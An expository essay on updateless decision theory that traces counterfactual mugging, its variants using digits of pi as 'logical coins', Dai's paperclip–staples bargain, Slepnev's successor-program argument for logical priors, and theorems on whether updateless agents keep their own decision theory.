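# Updateless decision theory and priors that give weight to known mathematical falsehoods

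## Deciding without updating, and uncertainty about mathematics

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should carry out the plan that looked best before it saw any evidence, even if the evidence has since shown that the plan will lose. On most other theories, the agent learns from the evidence first and then picks the best act given what it has learned. The two approaches nearly always lead to the same choice. They differ mainly when someone can predict what the agent would do in situations that may never arise, and rewards or penalizes the agent based on that prediction.

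The theory came out of discussions on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, started in February 2009. That March Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, the thought experiment that best shows what is odd about deciding without updating. In August Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which contains the first version of UDT. The post does not yet use that name, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology.

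Uncertainty about mathematics creates a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that chooses its plan before proving a theorem will have given weight to the possibility that the theorem is false. After proving the theorem, it may find that the plan requires it to pay money for a benefit it could have received only if the theorem were false, which was never possible. People who accept UDT for coin tosses disagree about whether to accept it in this case too.

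### Priors, updating and policies

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it has before some piece of evidence arrives. Updating means revising those probabilities once the evidence is in. The usual rule for doing so is conditionalization, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* builds it from the definition of conditional probability:

P(S/T) = P(S & T) / P(T)

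An agent that learns only T should set its new probability for S to its old conditional probability P(S/T). Suppose an urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before the first draw, the probability that the second ball will be red is 1/2. The first ball turns out to be red. The prior probability that the first two balls would both be red was 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9. Dividing this by 1/2, the prior probability that the first ball would be red, gives 4/9 as the new probability that the second ball will be red.

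An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) calls the ordinary way of choosing "naive decision theory". The agent updates its prior on the data, uses the updated probabilities to calculate the expected utility of every available act, and takes the act with the highest expected utility. An agent that chooses by its updated beliefs in this way is updateful.

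UDT replaces the act with the policy. A policy is a rule that says what to do for each thing the agent might observe. An agent that might see a red light or a green one, and can stop or go in either case, has four policies to choose from. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the forum's reference page on the theory, the best agent is the one with the best policy as estimated by its prior beliefs, where "best" means highest in expected utility. If w ranges over the ways the world might be, the value of a policy π is

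EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

and the P(w) in this sum is the prior. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, looks up what that policy prescribes for the observation it has in fact made, and does that. At no point does it revise P(w).

A policy chosen without updating can still respond to evidence in as much detail as anyone likes. Suppose that the payoff in each world depends only on what the agent does upon the observation it makes in that world. The sum then splits into groups of terms, one for each possible observation, and the best policy overall is the one that does best within each group. Inside a group, the weights are the prior probabilities of the worlds where the agent makes that observation. Conditionalization would divide all of those weights by the same number, which cannot change which act is best. So the best policy has the agent do just what an updateful agent would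 do. Dai used the urn to make this point. He imagined a program that must predict the colour of each ball and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The policy with the best average score by the prior is to give red, after any history of draws, a probability equal to the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is 4/9 after one red ball.

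The argument's premise can fail in games that contain what AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots", mechanical parts of the environment that respond to the player's strategy for some situation whether or not the player ever faces it. The payoff in one world can then depend on what the agent would do in another. The groups of terms no longer separate, and the best policy may include an act that no updateful agent would perform.

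### Counterfactual Mugging

Nesov's thought experiment is the simplest case of this kind. Omega, a completely honest predictor whose predictions the agent has every reason to trust, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent's decision has no other consequences.

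| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the expected value of refusing is zero. After learning that the coin landed tails, an updateful agent assigns heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 no longer counts in its calculation. It refuses because paying would only lose it $100. An updateless agent still gives heads and tails a weight of one half each, as in its prior, so it pays.

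An agent that had heard of the game in advance could get the $4,950 without any new theory. Nesov suggests that it could sign a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega. Paying $100 would then cost less than refusing, even after tails. But he rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed. LessWrong's page on the thought experiment reports general agreement that an agent able to commit itself beforehand should do so; the disagreement is over what an agent should do without a commitment.

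The two leading decision theories are hard to reconcile with that agreement. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, while evidential decision theory counts whatever the act is evidence for. Agents of both kinds refuse to pay Omega after tails, yet both would have bound themselves to pay if asked early enough. The evidential agent would do so at any time before it sees the coin, but the causal agent would do so only before Omega examines it to make the prediction, because after that nothing the agent does can change what Omega has found. (This assumes that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is a simulation inside Omega's prediction.) LessWrong classes this reversal as dynamic inconsistency, as when someone sets an early alarm in the evening and silences it in the morning. UDT removes the inconsistency by having the agent act as though it had already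 made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

Commenters under Nesov's post immediately disagreed about whether that is a reason to pay. One asked readers to imagine that the coin had landed the other way, and that Omega said it would have given them $10,000 if it had not foreseen their refusal. Anyone in that position would wish they were the sort of person who pays. The commenter argued that since the two outcomes were equally likely, anyone should want to be that sort of person now, and should therefore pay. The reply was that the coin has landed, so the outcomes are no longer equally likely, and that with no second round, handing over $100 does not change the chance of receiving $10,000.

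Nesov tried to rule out the easy ways of softening this. In a postscript, he stipulates that the deal is unique, so the agent gains nothing from a reputation for paying. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic. Even if the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics is right, and every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, the coin lands tails in all but a negligible share of the branches. This means no equally real counterpart of the agent receives the $10,000, and the probability of one half in the calculation reflects only the agent's earlier ignorance.

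UDT's recommendation therefore depends on which possibilities the prior includes and how much weight each one gets, as another commenter's objection shows. The commenter imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega, and asks why an agent should prepare for Omega and not for No-mega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better as long as p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent that thinks No-mega is much less likely than Omega will pay, while one whose prior puts p above that threshold will refuse.

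### Uncertainty about what the axioms settle

The prior for a coin or an urn is not hard to find, but it is less clear what a prior should contain when the uncertainty is about mathematics. For example, the definition of pi and the axioms of arithmetic fix whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even, and no experiment bears on the matter, but someone who has not computed the digit does not know which it is. Five of the ten possible digits are even, so without a reason to favour either parity, it seems reasonable to assign each a probability of one half and bet accordingly. Uncertainty about a mathematical or logical statement whose truth value the axioms already settle is called logical uncertainty.

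Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If T entails S, then "S and T" is true in exactly the cases where T is true, so P(S & T) = P(T), and by the definition given above P(S/T) = 1. The axioms entail the parity of every digit of pi, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must also be certain of the parity of every digit, or it violates the rules of probability. This idealisation, in which the agent is certain of every logical truth and gives probability zero to every logical falsehood, is called logical omniscience.

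The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, saw this difficulty in his own work. A person who has to stake money on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with his theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking remarked that the problem is entirely general. Philosophers still disagree about how to respond. Some keep logical omniscience as a standard for ideally rational agents, though no human meets it, while others would weaken the rules of probability so that ordinary ignorance of mathematics no longer violates them.

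A theory of choice for agents with limited time can hardly depend on that dispute being settled. UDT in particular relies on guesses about mathematics, as its first formulation shows.

### Wei Dai's first version

Dai's post models the agent as a computer program, S. It receives an input X, a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. Dai asks what follows if S, given X, returns Y rather than some other string Z. Clearly, any larger program that calls S with input X will receive Y and carry on from there. Other consequences take some reasoning to find. For example, if a larger program calls a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, the choice of Y also determines what happens in that program. Dai treats the physical universe as another program, or as a mathematical object, that contains S.

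The agent has a list of programs it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, which are the universes it might inhabit, and a utility function over the ways all of these might run. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution over those ways of running and calculates the expected utility. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never updates on its input. On receiving X, it may notice that some programs never call S with that input and do not otherwise depend on its output. It can leave these out of the comparison because they add the same amount to every option, but it does not need to set their probabilities to zero.

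Counterfactual Mugging can be written in a few lines of code. Heads and tails are swapped from Nesov's version, so the agent pays on heads. The agent starts with $100. If it pays on heads and Omega predicts this, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses and Omega predicts that, it ends with $100 either way. Paying is therefore better by an average of $4,950, the same figure as in Nesov's version.

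To get that result, however, the agent needs to know how Omega's prediction relates to its own choice. In the code, the prediction is the output of another program that examines S. That output is a mathematical fact, which the agent may not have time to derive. Dai writes that an agent cannot in general be certain of the consequences of its choices, because it is "not logically omniscient", and he gives it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that produces reasonable beliefs about those consequences. In the mugging, the subroutine has to estimate how much more likely a prediction of "give" becomes if S returns "give". At these stakes, an increase of more than one percentage point makes paying worthwhile. Dai does not say how the subroutine should make this estimate. He calls the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem, and describes even the use of expected utility for it as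 a temporary placeholder.

Later restatements tidied the theory but did not explain how the mathematical intuition works. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the intuition as a function M that takes an input, an output and a possible history of all the programs, and returns a probability. The formalism requires only that these probabilities be non-negative and add up to one. McAllister says that how the intuition works is not part of the formalism, because Dai does not discuss it.

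McAllister also describes Dai's own revision, UDT1.1, which chooses whole policies. The 2009 version chose an output for each input separately, so its choices could conflict. In an example on LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and picks either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have picked differently on the other result. An agent that considers each result separately, and expects that it would pick $10 on the other one, will pick $10. If it compares all four policies instead, it will see that picking $20 whatever the coin shows is best. A UDT1.1 agent can therefore calculate its policy without using the input, and consult the input only afterwards to find which output the policy gives for it.

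An agent that does not update on observations still learns things while it calculates. Suppose that what one of the programs on its list does depends on whether a certain distant digit of pi is even or odd. If the mathematical intuition runs briefly, it will presumably give each parity a probability of one half. If it runs for longer, it may compute the digit, and from then on it will return one or zero. The agent has received no input and has not conditionalized on anything, yet its probabilities have changed, and the policy it judges best may have changed with them. In the mugging, the agent keeps the one half it gave to heads even after seeing the coin land tails. If Omega had used the parity of the digit instead of a coin, should the agent keep the one half it gave to the wrong parity even after working out the right one? Neither Dai's post nor McAllister's restatement settles whether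 "do not update" covers the results of an agent's own calculations.

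## Test cases that replace the coin with a digit of pi

Later in 2009 Nesov turned this question into a thought experiment. Omega tells the agent that it has worked out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay when the digit was even. A mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss is called a logical coin, and this game is called logical counterfactual mugging, or sometimes counterlogical mugging.

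The stakes are the same as in the original game, so an agent that gives each parity a probability of one half again values the policy of paying at $4,950. Once the agent knows the digit is 8, it can only lose $100 by paying.

The two cases differ in whether the world where the $10,000 is paid is logically possible. If a coin lands tails, we can still describe a world where it landed heads without contradiction, but a full description of a world where the 10,000th digit of pi is odd would contain one. Nesov wrote the case to persuade people that this difference matters less than it seems to, since his coin was deterministic and was never going to land heads either.

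Unlike a coin flip, a digit of pi can also be looked up by Omega before it decides which game to offer. One reader objected that this gives Omega a reliable way to take people's money. Nesov replied that Omega is not trying to win, and that its decision to run the game does not depend on the digit. The $4,950 figure depends on that stipulation. If Omega had searched for an even digit before making its offer, an agent that knew this would give "odd" a probability well below one half. At these stakes, paying is not worthwhile if that probability is below about 1%.

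### How Omega tests the agent

To explain what Omega predicts, Nesov moves to the next digit. The 10,001st is 5, which is odd, so Omega now has to decide whether to hand over the $10,000. Suppose the agent runs this line of code, in which Pi(n) calculates the nth digit:

`if(Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100");`

This agent pays only when the digit is odd, and Omega never asks for money when the digit is odd. If Omega simply runs the code with n = 10,001, the program calculates a 5 and gives $100. But Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were even, and running the code has not answered that. So Nesov's Omega alters the code. It replaces Is_Odd(Pi(n)) with the value "false" and runs what remains:

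`if(false) then Give("$100");`

The altered program gives nothing, so the agent does not get the $10,000. It is an ordinary program that differs from the agent's own, and it contains no contradiction. Nesov says that people do the same thing when they think about a coin, in that they take the agent's state of mind, swap "heads" for "tails", and ask what the agent would do.

Omega could run its test in two other ways. It could leave the code alone and falsely tell the agent that the digit is even. Or the game could pick the index n at random, in which case Omega can ask what the agent would do at a different index, where the digit really is even. The choice of test matters a great deal to the agent above, which does its own arithmetic:

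| Omega's test when the digit is 5 | What the program does | Does the agent get $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it falsely that the digit is even | Ignores the report, calculates a 5, pays | Yes |
| Replace Is_Odd(Pi(n)) with "false" | Does not pay | No |
| Run it with n = 10,000 instead | Calculates an 8, does not pay | No |

If Omega relies on false reports, this program never loses. It collects $10,000 when the digit is odd and keeps its $100 when the digit is even. Nesov's case grew out of an argument with another forum member, who had claimed that an agent could win in either case by calculating the digit and acting on the result. Nesov answered that Omega asks what the agent would do if the digit were different, not what the agent will actually calculate.

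A false report works well enough on an agent that cannot check it. The agent must rely on Omega for the parity, so Omega can learn what it would do on hearing "even" by telling it "even". A random index works on any agent because it removes the false mathematics from the problem. The 10,000th digit is even and the 10,001st is odd, and chance decides which of them the agent faces. Nesov describes the random index as a perfect analogy with a coin toss. If an agent can calculate the digit, only the altered code tests how it would respond to a value that the digit does not have.

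To alter the code, Omega has to find the right part of it. The agent learns the result of a coin toss from a single observation, which Omega can replace with another. But the agent has to calculate the parity of a digit, and that calculation might be spread through the whole program in a form nobody would recognize. Nesov thinks the question identifies the calculation, since the agent and Omega are both talking about the parity of that digit, though others deny that this always gives the test a definite result.

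Dai also noticed that an agent that calculates the digit and gets "even" might be either the real agent, facing an even digit, or the altered copy that Omega is running because the digit is odd. The agent cannot tell which it is, so it has a reason to act as if the parity were still open, without believing that the digit could have been different. If that is right, Nesov's case concerns an agent's uncertainty about its own code, and the agent need not give any weight to a false mathematical statement.

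### Paperclips and staples

Three years later, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) described a case with much higher stakes. The agent is a paperclip maximizer, which values only the number of paperclips in the universe. Omega says that it calculated the millionth digit of pi and used the digit's parity to decide what kind of universe to make and who should run it. The agent confirms with its own calculator that the digit is odd.

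| Millionth digit of pi | What the universe can produce | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Odd (the truth) | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples | The paperclip maximizer |
| Even | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples | A staples maximizer |

Whatever the digit is, control goes to the agent that can do less with it. A staples maximizer asks the paperclip maximizer to hand over the universe, arguing that before either knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap.

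By the earlier probabilities, it is right about that. The paperclip maximizer expects 0.5 × 10^10 paperclips if both agents keep what they are given, and 0.5 × 10^20, ten billion times as many, if both hand over control. Now that it has checked the digit, it can have 10^10 paperclips by keeping control or none by giving it up. An agent that pays in Nesov's game loses $100, whereas an agent that hands over control here loses everything it cares about.

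The comparison assumes that the staples maximizer would have handed over control if the digit had been even. Several of Dai's readers said they would consider the swap only on that condition. One of them described the game as having a winner, who gets control, and a loser, who does not. If the winner cooperates, it gets nothing and the loser gets 10^20 of what it wants. If the winner refuses, it gets 10^10 and the loser gets nothing. While neither knows which it is, both gain by agreeing to cooperate. Once they know, the winner has no reason to give anything up and the loser has nothing to offer. So learning the digit rules out the better deal, whatever the digit is. The reader found this hard to accept, because it seems there ought to be some way to still get the 10^20.

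Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) treats the bargain as a variant of Counterfactual Mugging. In the discussion that followed, Dai said that a full statement of the mugging has to specify how Omega predicts an agent's behaviour in an impossible situation. In the bargain, each maximizer has to judge what the other would do if the digit were different, but Dai counts that judgement as part of solving the problem, not stating it. Slepnev was not sure that the difference matters much, since someone still has to make the judgement.

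Dai's practical example is two people who are building an AI together and want different things from it. They do not know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of their goals, which Dai treats as logical facts they have not worked out. They could decide now how much weight each person's goals will get, or let the AI decide later, when it knows more. If the staples maximizer is right, they could also do something stranger and bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

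### What the agent can calculate, and when

These cases are easy to confuse, but they put the agent in different positions with respect to the digit.

An agent that cannot calculate the digit is in much the same position as one that sees a coin land, because it learns the parity from Omega, and Omega's report is an observation like any other. A UDT agent therefore still gives each parity a probability of one half, which conflicts with nothing it has worked out for itself, and it pays, just as it does after tails.

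In Slepnev's version, the agent cannot yet calculate the digit but will be able to by the time Omega asks for the money. It must choose a decision procedure now, while each parity still has a probability of one half, and at those odds a plan to pay has an expected value of $4,950. When Omega asks, the agent will have a proof that the digit is even. Slepnev says the request will then look like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. The problem is clearest when the agent writes a successor that will face Omega in its place, and this version supplies the main argument for paying.

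An agent might already know the digit when it first hears of the game. Dai's paperclip maximizer comes close to this, because it wakes up with a working calculator and gets the answer before the staples maximizer arrives. It may never have understood the offer while still unsure of the parity. To value the deal using a probability of one half for each parity, it would have to set aside the answer and reason from a more ignorant state, and the phrase "the agent's prior" does not specify how ignorant that state should be.

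### From the 10,000th digit to "0 is odd"

Dai raised a version of this difficulty with Nesov in 2009. He asked whether the agent should still pay if Omega replaced "the 10,000th decimal digit of pi" with "the 10,000th positive integer", "the smallest non-negative integer", or simply "0". All of these are even, so each time Omega asks for $100 and says that it would have given $10,000 if the number had been odd. The cases differ only in how obvious it is that the $10,000 was never available.

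The natural reply is that the digit, unlike the parity of 0, is hard to calculate. Dai thought Nesov could not give this reply, because Nesov's agent can apparently work out the digit in its head. So someone who would pay in the digit case but not in the 0 case has to explain how the cases differ. Someone who would pay in both has to explain how anyone, including Omega, could work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Dai raised the same worry about his own bargain, asking what deal the paperclip maximizer would have made if it had not known that the first digit of pi was odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

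Nesov answered that the difference is one of degree. Almost nothing else the agent believes depends on the 10,000th digit, and everything it knows about that digit comes from a single procedure, so Omega can change the procedure and leave the rest alone. Much of arithmetic depends on the parity of small numbers, so changing that would take a much larger alteration, and no one has clear intuitions about what the result would be like.

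The alteration becomes difficult even in a small example. Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. With the method taught in school, the answer is 30 + 8 = 38. But someone who multiplies in binary adds 13 to twice 13 and gets 39, because they never multiply 3 by 3. Nesov asked which 3 × 3 the reader meant. In his view, the question has an answer only if the reader specifies a particular step in a particular calculation.

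A comment under Slepnev's post suggests that a logical coin may have to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent. No agent would ever have committed itself to paying if 1 = 1, because it would have seen at once that the other outcome was impossible, so the deal would never have looked good. This distinguishes 0 from the 10,000th digit for an agent that was once unable to calculate the digit, but not for an agent that has always found the digit as obvious as 0.

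### A straight bet on the digit

An agent still has reason to learn mathematics. Suppose someone offers it an ordinary bet on the 10,000th digit, which wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and lets it calculate the digit before answering. If each parity has a probability of one half, taking the bet without calculating is worth $4,950. Calculating first, and taking the bet only if the digit is odd, is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. The digit is 8, so the agent that calculates declines and saves $100. Nobody in these discussions thinks the agent should bet without calculating, unless the calculation costs more than the $50 it is expected to save.

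The amounts are the same in the bet and the mugging, yet calculating the digit helps with the bet and seems to hurt in the mugging. This is because what the agent wins in the bet if the digit is odd depends on what it does in that case, while in the mugging it depends on what the agent would do if the digit were *even*. An agent that calculates the digit and refuses to pay whenever it is even saves the $100 but also gives up the $10,000.

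*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Slepnev 2013), a report on a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the two cases. Slepnev wants a theory that pays in the mugging and still calculates before taking the bet. An agent that keeps giving each parity a probability of one half, but compares only "accept" with "decline", will accept the bet at $4,950 without doing any arithmetic. It also has to consider the plan of calculating first. To value that plan at $5,000, it must assume that if the digit were odd, a calculation of the digit would come out odd too. Though it sounds trivial, this is an assumption about how arithmetic would work in a situation that arithmetic rules out.

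### Paying whichever way the digit falls

In the mugging, an agent that pays gets nothing back in the actual world. Chris Leong and Slepnev independently thought of the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, a variant without this feature. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

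In 2020 Leong applied the idea to the 10,000th digit of pi. He had assumed at first that this was impossible, because the digit could not have come out differently. He then decided that Omega only needs to predict how the agent would respond to a *report* that the digit has the other parity, and an agent can receive a false report without anything in mathematics being false. There are four policies:

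| Policy | If the digit is odd | If the digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on either report | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only if told "odd" | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only if told "even" | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Whatever the digit is, an agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 and one that never pays ends up with nothing. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski calls cases like this "all-upside" because the agent that ignores what it has learned does better in the situation it is in. The mugging is "mixed-upside" because any benefit goes to the agent as it would have been if things had turned out differently.

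The middle rows show why Leong's case is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent hears that the digit is even and treats its answer to the report "odd" as already fixed. Refusing then saves it $100, whatever the other answer is. The same is true if it hears "odd", so an agent that reasons this way refuses on both reports and gets nothing.

Leong later rewrote the coin version to make it harder to dismiss. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would do if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. Omega then explains the game and asks for $1. If it predicted that the agent would have refused, it does $1 million of damage to the agent. One reader replied that his other self does not exist, so nobody can be punished for what that self would do. But his reply showed that he would refuse on either result, so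 Omega would predict a refusal and he would suffer the damage.

Leong thinks that anyone who pays in the logical version of this game should also pay in logical counterfactual mugging. A reply to his 2020 post doubts that this follows. An agent can pay in Leong's game because it expects its answers to the two reports to match, so paying is evidence that it will receive $10,000 in the actual world. Evidential decision theory recommends paying for that reason, without giving any weight to a world in which the digit is different. The same agent could refuse to pay in the mugging, because once it knows that the digit is even, nothing it does is evidence that it will be paid.

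## The case for paying after the digit is known

The best argument for paying in logical counterfactual mugging, set out by Slepnev in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, starts from the situation before anyone has calculated the digit. It assumes that an agent can bet sensibly on a digit it has not calculated, and that an agent with a good decision theory should not want to replace that theory with another.

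### Writing a successor

UDT is meant to make precommitment unnecessary. Slepnev tests this on mathematics by treating a precommitment as an AI's decision to write a program that acts in its place.

Suppose the AI has to write a program P that will face Omega in the game with the digit of pi. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but P will be able to. Whatever P wins or loses goes to the AI, so the two have no conflict of interest.

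The AI can decide only whether P will pay when asked, not what the digit is or how Omega runs the game. So writing P amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half values that bet at $4,950, so it accepts by writing a P that pays.

P then calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and hands over $100. If the AI would have refused in P's place, it has written a program that decides differently from itself, because it expected its own way of deciding to do worse. Such an AI is not reflectively consistent, because a reflectively consistent agent would not choose to replace its own way of deciding with another. To be reflectively consistent, the AI would have to decide as P does and keep using the probabilities it had before the calculation, whatever it later proves. Slepnev,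 who finds this conclusion startling, calls the fixed set of probabilities a "logical prior".

One could avoid the problem by denying that the AI should assign probabilities to digits of pi at all. Slepnev suggested that his argument might show only that it is odd to represent ignorance of mathematics by probabilities. But an agent without such probabilities could not take even the straight bet on the digit, where nobody predicts anything and the odds are good.

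### Is there only one thing to decide?

Slepnev had first tried out the argument in the discussion of Dai's bargain between the paperclip and staples maximizers. Nesov objected there to the claim that the AI can supply only one bit, "pay" or "refuse", because an agent can refer to a fact it cannot calculate. The AI could write a P that calculates the digit and then acts differently depending on whether it is odd or even. Slepnev briefly thought this objection had refuted his argument.

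McAllister pointed out that the extra freedom gives P no advantage in this game. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, the losing parity, so once P has been asked, it can learn nothing more from the calculation. A P that pays if the digit is odd and refuses if it is even will therefore refuse whenever Omega asks.

This answer depends on how Omega tests the program. If Omega relied on false reports, a P that does its own arithmetic and pays only on odd digits would never lose, and would beat both of the options Slepnev allows. His argument therefore works only if Omega alters the code, as Nesov's does.

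Nesov accepted that there was only one bit, but thought it should be "refuse". A UDT agent learns from an ordinary observation which of several situations it is in, and the other situations keep their value. Omega's request also shows that the digit is even, so the situation in which the agent would have received the money does not exist, and Nesov gave it a value of zero. He thought it was new for UDT that being in one branch of a policy should change the value of the other branches.

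Nesov changed his mind about the bargain more than once. He first said that both maximizers can find out the digit and should use it, so the paperclip maximizer should keep control of the universe. Dai then asked him to suppose that Omega had explained the game earlier, when the maximizer could not yet find out the digit, and had offered to replace it with an agent that would later hand over control. Given the odds at that point, accepting looks far better, and Nesov admitted that he no longer knew the right decision. He later decided again that the maximizer should keep control, then took that back. Dai said that he was in a similar state.

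### From the successor to the agent itself

Even if Slepnev is right about P, he has shown only what an agent should write while it doesn't know the digit, and someone who already knows the digit is in a different position. According to a comment under his post, a logical prior is very likely the right answer if we want to know what kind of AI to write, but Dai was asking which decision theory to *follow*, which seems a much harder question.

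A reader of Dai's bargain was willing to let the two answers differ for a while. If an agent finds itself refusing Omega, that need not be bad news, since its designers probably got lucky after mistakenly failing to build it to pay. The agent should still change itself, and anything it builds, to pay in future.

Reflective consistency is supposed to close this gap. An agent that refuses today but builds successors that will pay tomorrow applies one standard to itself and another to everything it makes. It could build successors that also refuse, but then it would be turning down a bet it values at $4,950. A practical concern raised on LessWrong is that an AI whose choices reverse over time has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

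The successor argument fixes P's answer to a single question. A comment under *in defense of anthropically updating edt*, a post about evidential decision theory, gives a reason to install a whole method of choosing. Suppose an agent expects its future self to act against its present preferences, but also to have much more computing power. Writing down a specific policy now would be a mistake, because the future self will be better at finding a good one. The agent does better to make its future self updateless and leave the details to it. According to the comment, this situation is likely to be common, so most agents would eventually descend from ones that had made this change.

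Skeptics think it is circular to defend paying on the grounds that it does best in advance. Paying does better on average, but the average includes the case where the digit is odd, and the dispute is over whether that case should still count. Defenders reply that when we think about the mugging in general, we don't know how the coin landed, so both outcomes are open to us. They add that we work out a decision theory now to guide what we do later.

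I think that reply works better for coins than for digits. Anyone who reads about the original mugging doesn't know how the toss came out, whereas a reader of Nesov's version learns in the first few lines that the 10,000th digit is 8. A skeptic can also always describe a case where Omega turns up without warning, so the agent had no chance to think about the game before learning the digit.

### Caring about worlds that could not exist

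If the prior consists of probabilities, an agent that has proved a digit is even but still gives a weight of one half to its being odd seems to be making a mistake. Some people who work on UDT avoid this conclusion by reading the prior as a caring measure. On this reading, P(w) is how much the agent values what happens in world w, rather than how likely it thinks w is to be real. An agent can then be certain that the coin landed tails and still pay, because it cares about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads.

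Slepnev applies the same reading to mathematics. The designer of an updateless AI already has to decide how much the AI should care about worlds with different physics, and Slepnev considers that choice arbitrary. The designer would also have to give the AI "logical degrees of caring" about worlds where mathematical questions have different answers. Such an agent would not be wrong about the digit, but it would keep accepting deals that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, and Slepnev doubts that anyone should want that.

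Nesov thinks the proposal makes a type error. In his view, an agent can care about mathematical structures, such as the natural numbers, while mathematical statements refer to those structures and so belong to the agent's description of the world. He allows that there might be a prior over abstract structures, perhaps expressed using statements about them, but it would not be a prior over the statements. This matters for the mugging because the usual axioms of arithmetic settle the 10,000th digit of pi, so the digit is even in every structure that satisfies them. If an agent cares only about those structures, it cares about none in which the digit is odd.

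The caring measure also fits awkwardly with the bet that started the argument. An agent that cares only about what is mathematically possible will still bet at even odds before it calculates the digit, because it does not know which parity is possible. Its probability of one half reflects ignorance, which the calculation removes. Another agent might give each parity one half because it cares equally about both, and it would have a reason to pay even after the calculation. Both agents accept the same bet and write the same P. So Slepnev's argument does not need the caring measure, and an agent's willingness to write a P that pays is no evidence that it cares about worlds with different arithmetic.

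### Would an updateless agent keep its own theory?

Reflective consistency favours UDT only if UDT is reflectively consistent, which was long a conjecture. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) knew of no published theorem on the question, and sketched several in *Understanding Trust*. They say that a set of an agent's properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time.

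UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, provably never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that an agent's expected utility depends only on what its policy does and not on how the agent comes to do it. Suppose one policy has the agent rewire itself today so that it will press a green button tomorrow, and another has it pretend to rewire itself today and press the button tomorrow anyway. The two are equally good under this assumption, and UDT1.1 compares every policy, so it has no reason to strictly prefer the one with the rewiring.

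Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying. A single calculation settles everything in advance, so the earlier agent has no later decision to trust. A realistic agent has to do new thinking when it reaches a new situation, and its earlier self cannot predict exactly what it will decide.

Dai's first version of UDT chooses one response at a time and is closer to this. The most informative of their theorems about it needs stronger assumptions, such as that each self-modification can change only one response, and that the agent knows how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

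None of these theorems covers an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. Demski and colleagues list conditions they conjecture would be enough, but describe the ideas as preliminary. An agent that has hardly begun to compute can believe almost anything, so it is not obvious why its later self should honour the commitments it would have made then.

A variant of Counterfactual Mugging illustrates how an updateless agent might cope with a bad prior. Omega asks for $10 on heads and may give $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice flips first. If Omega awards the $100 according to what the agent would have done after seeing those same flips, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead awards the money with a probability that averages over all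 the practice flips the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore the flips and pay as though the coin were fair.

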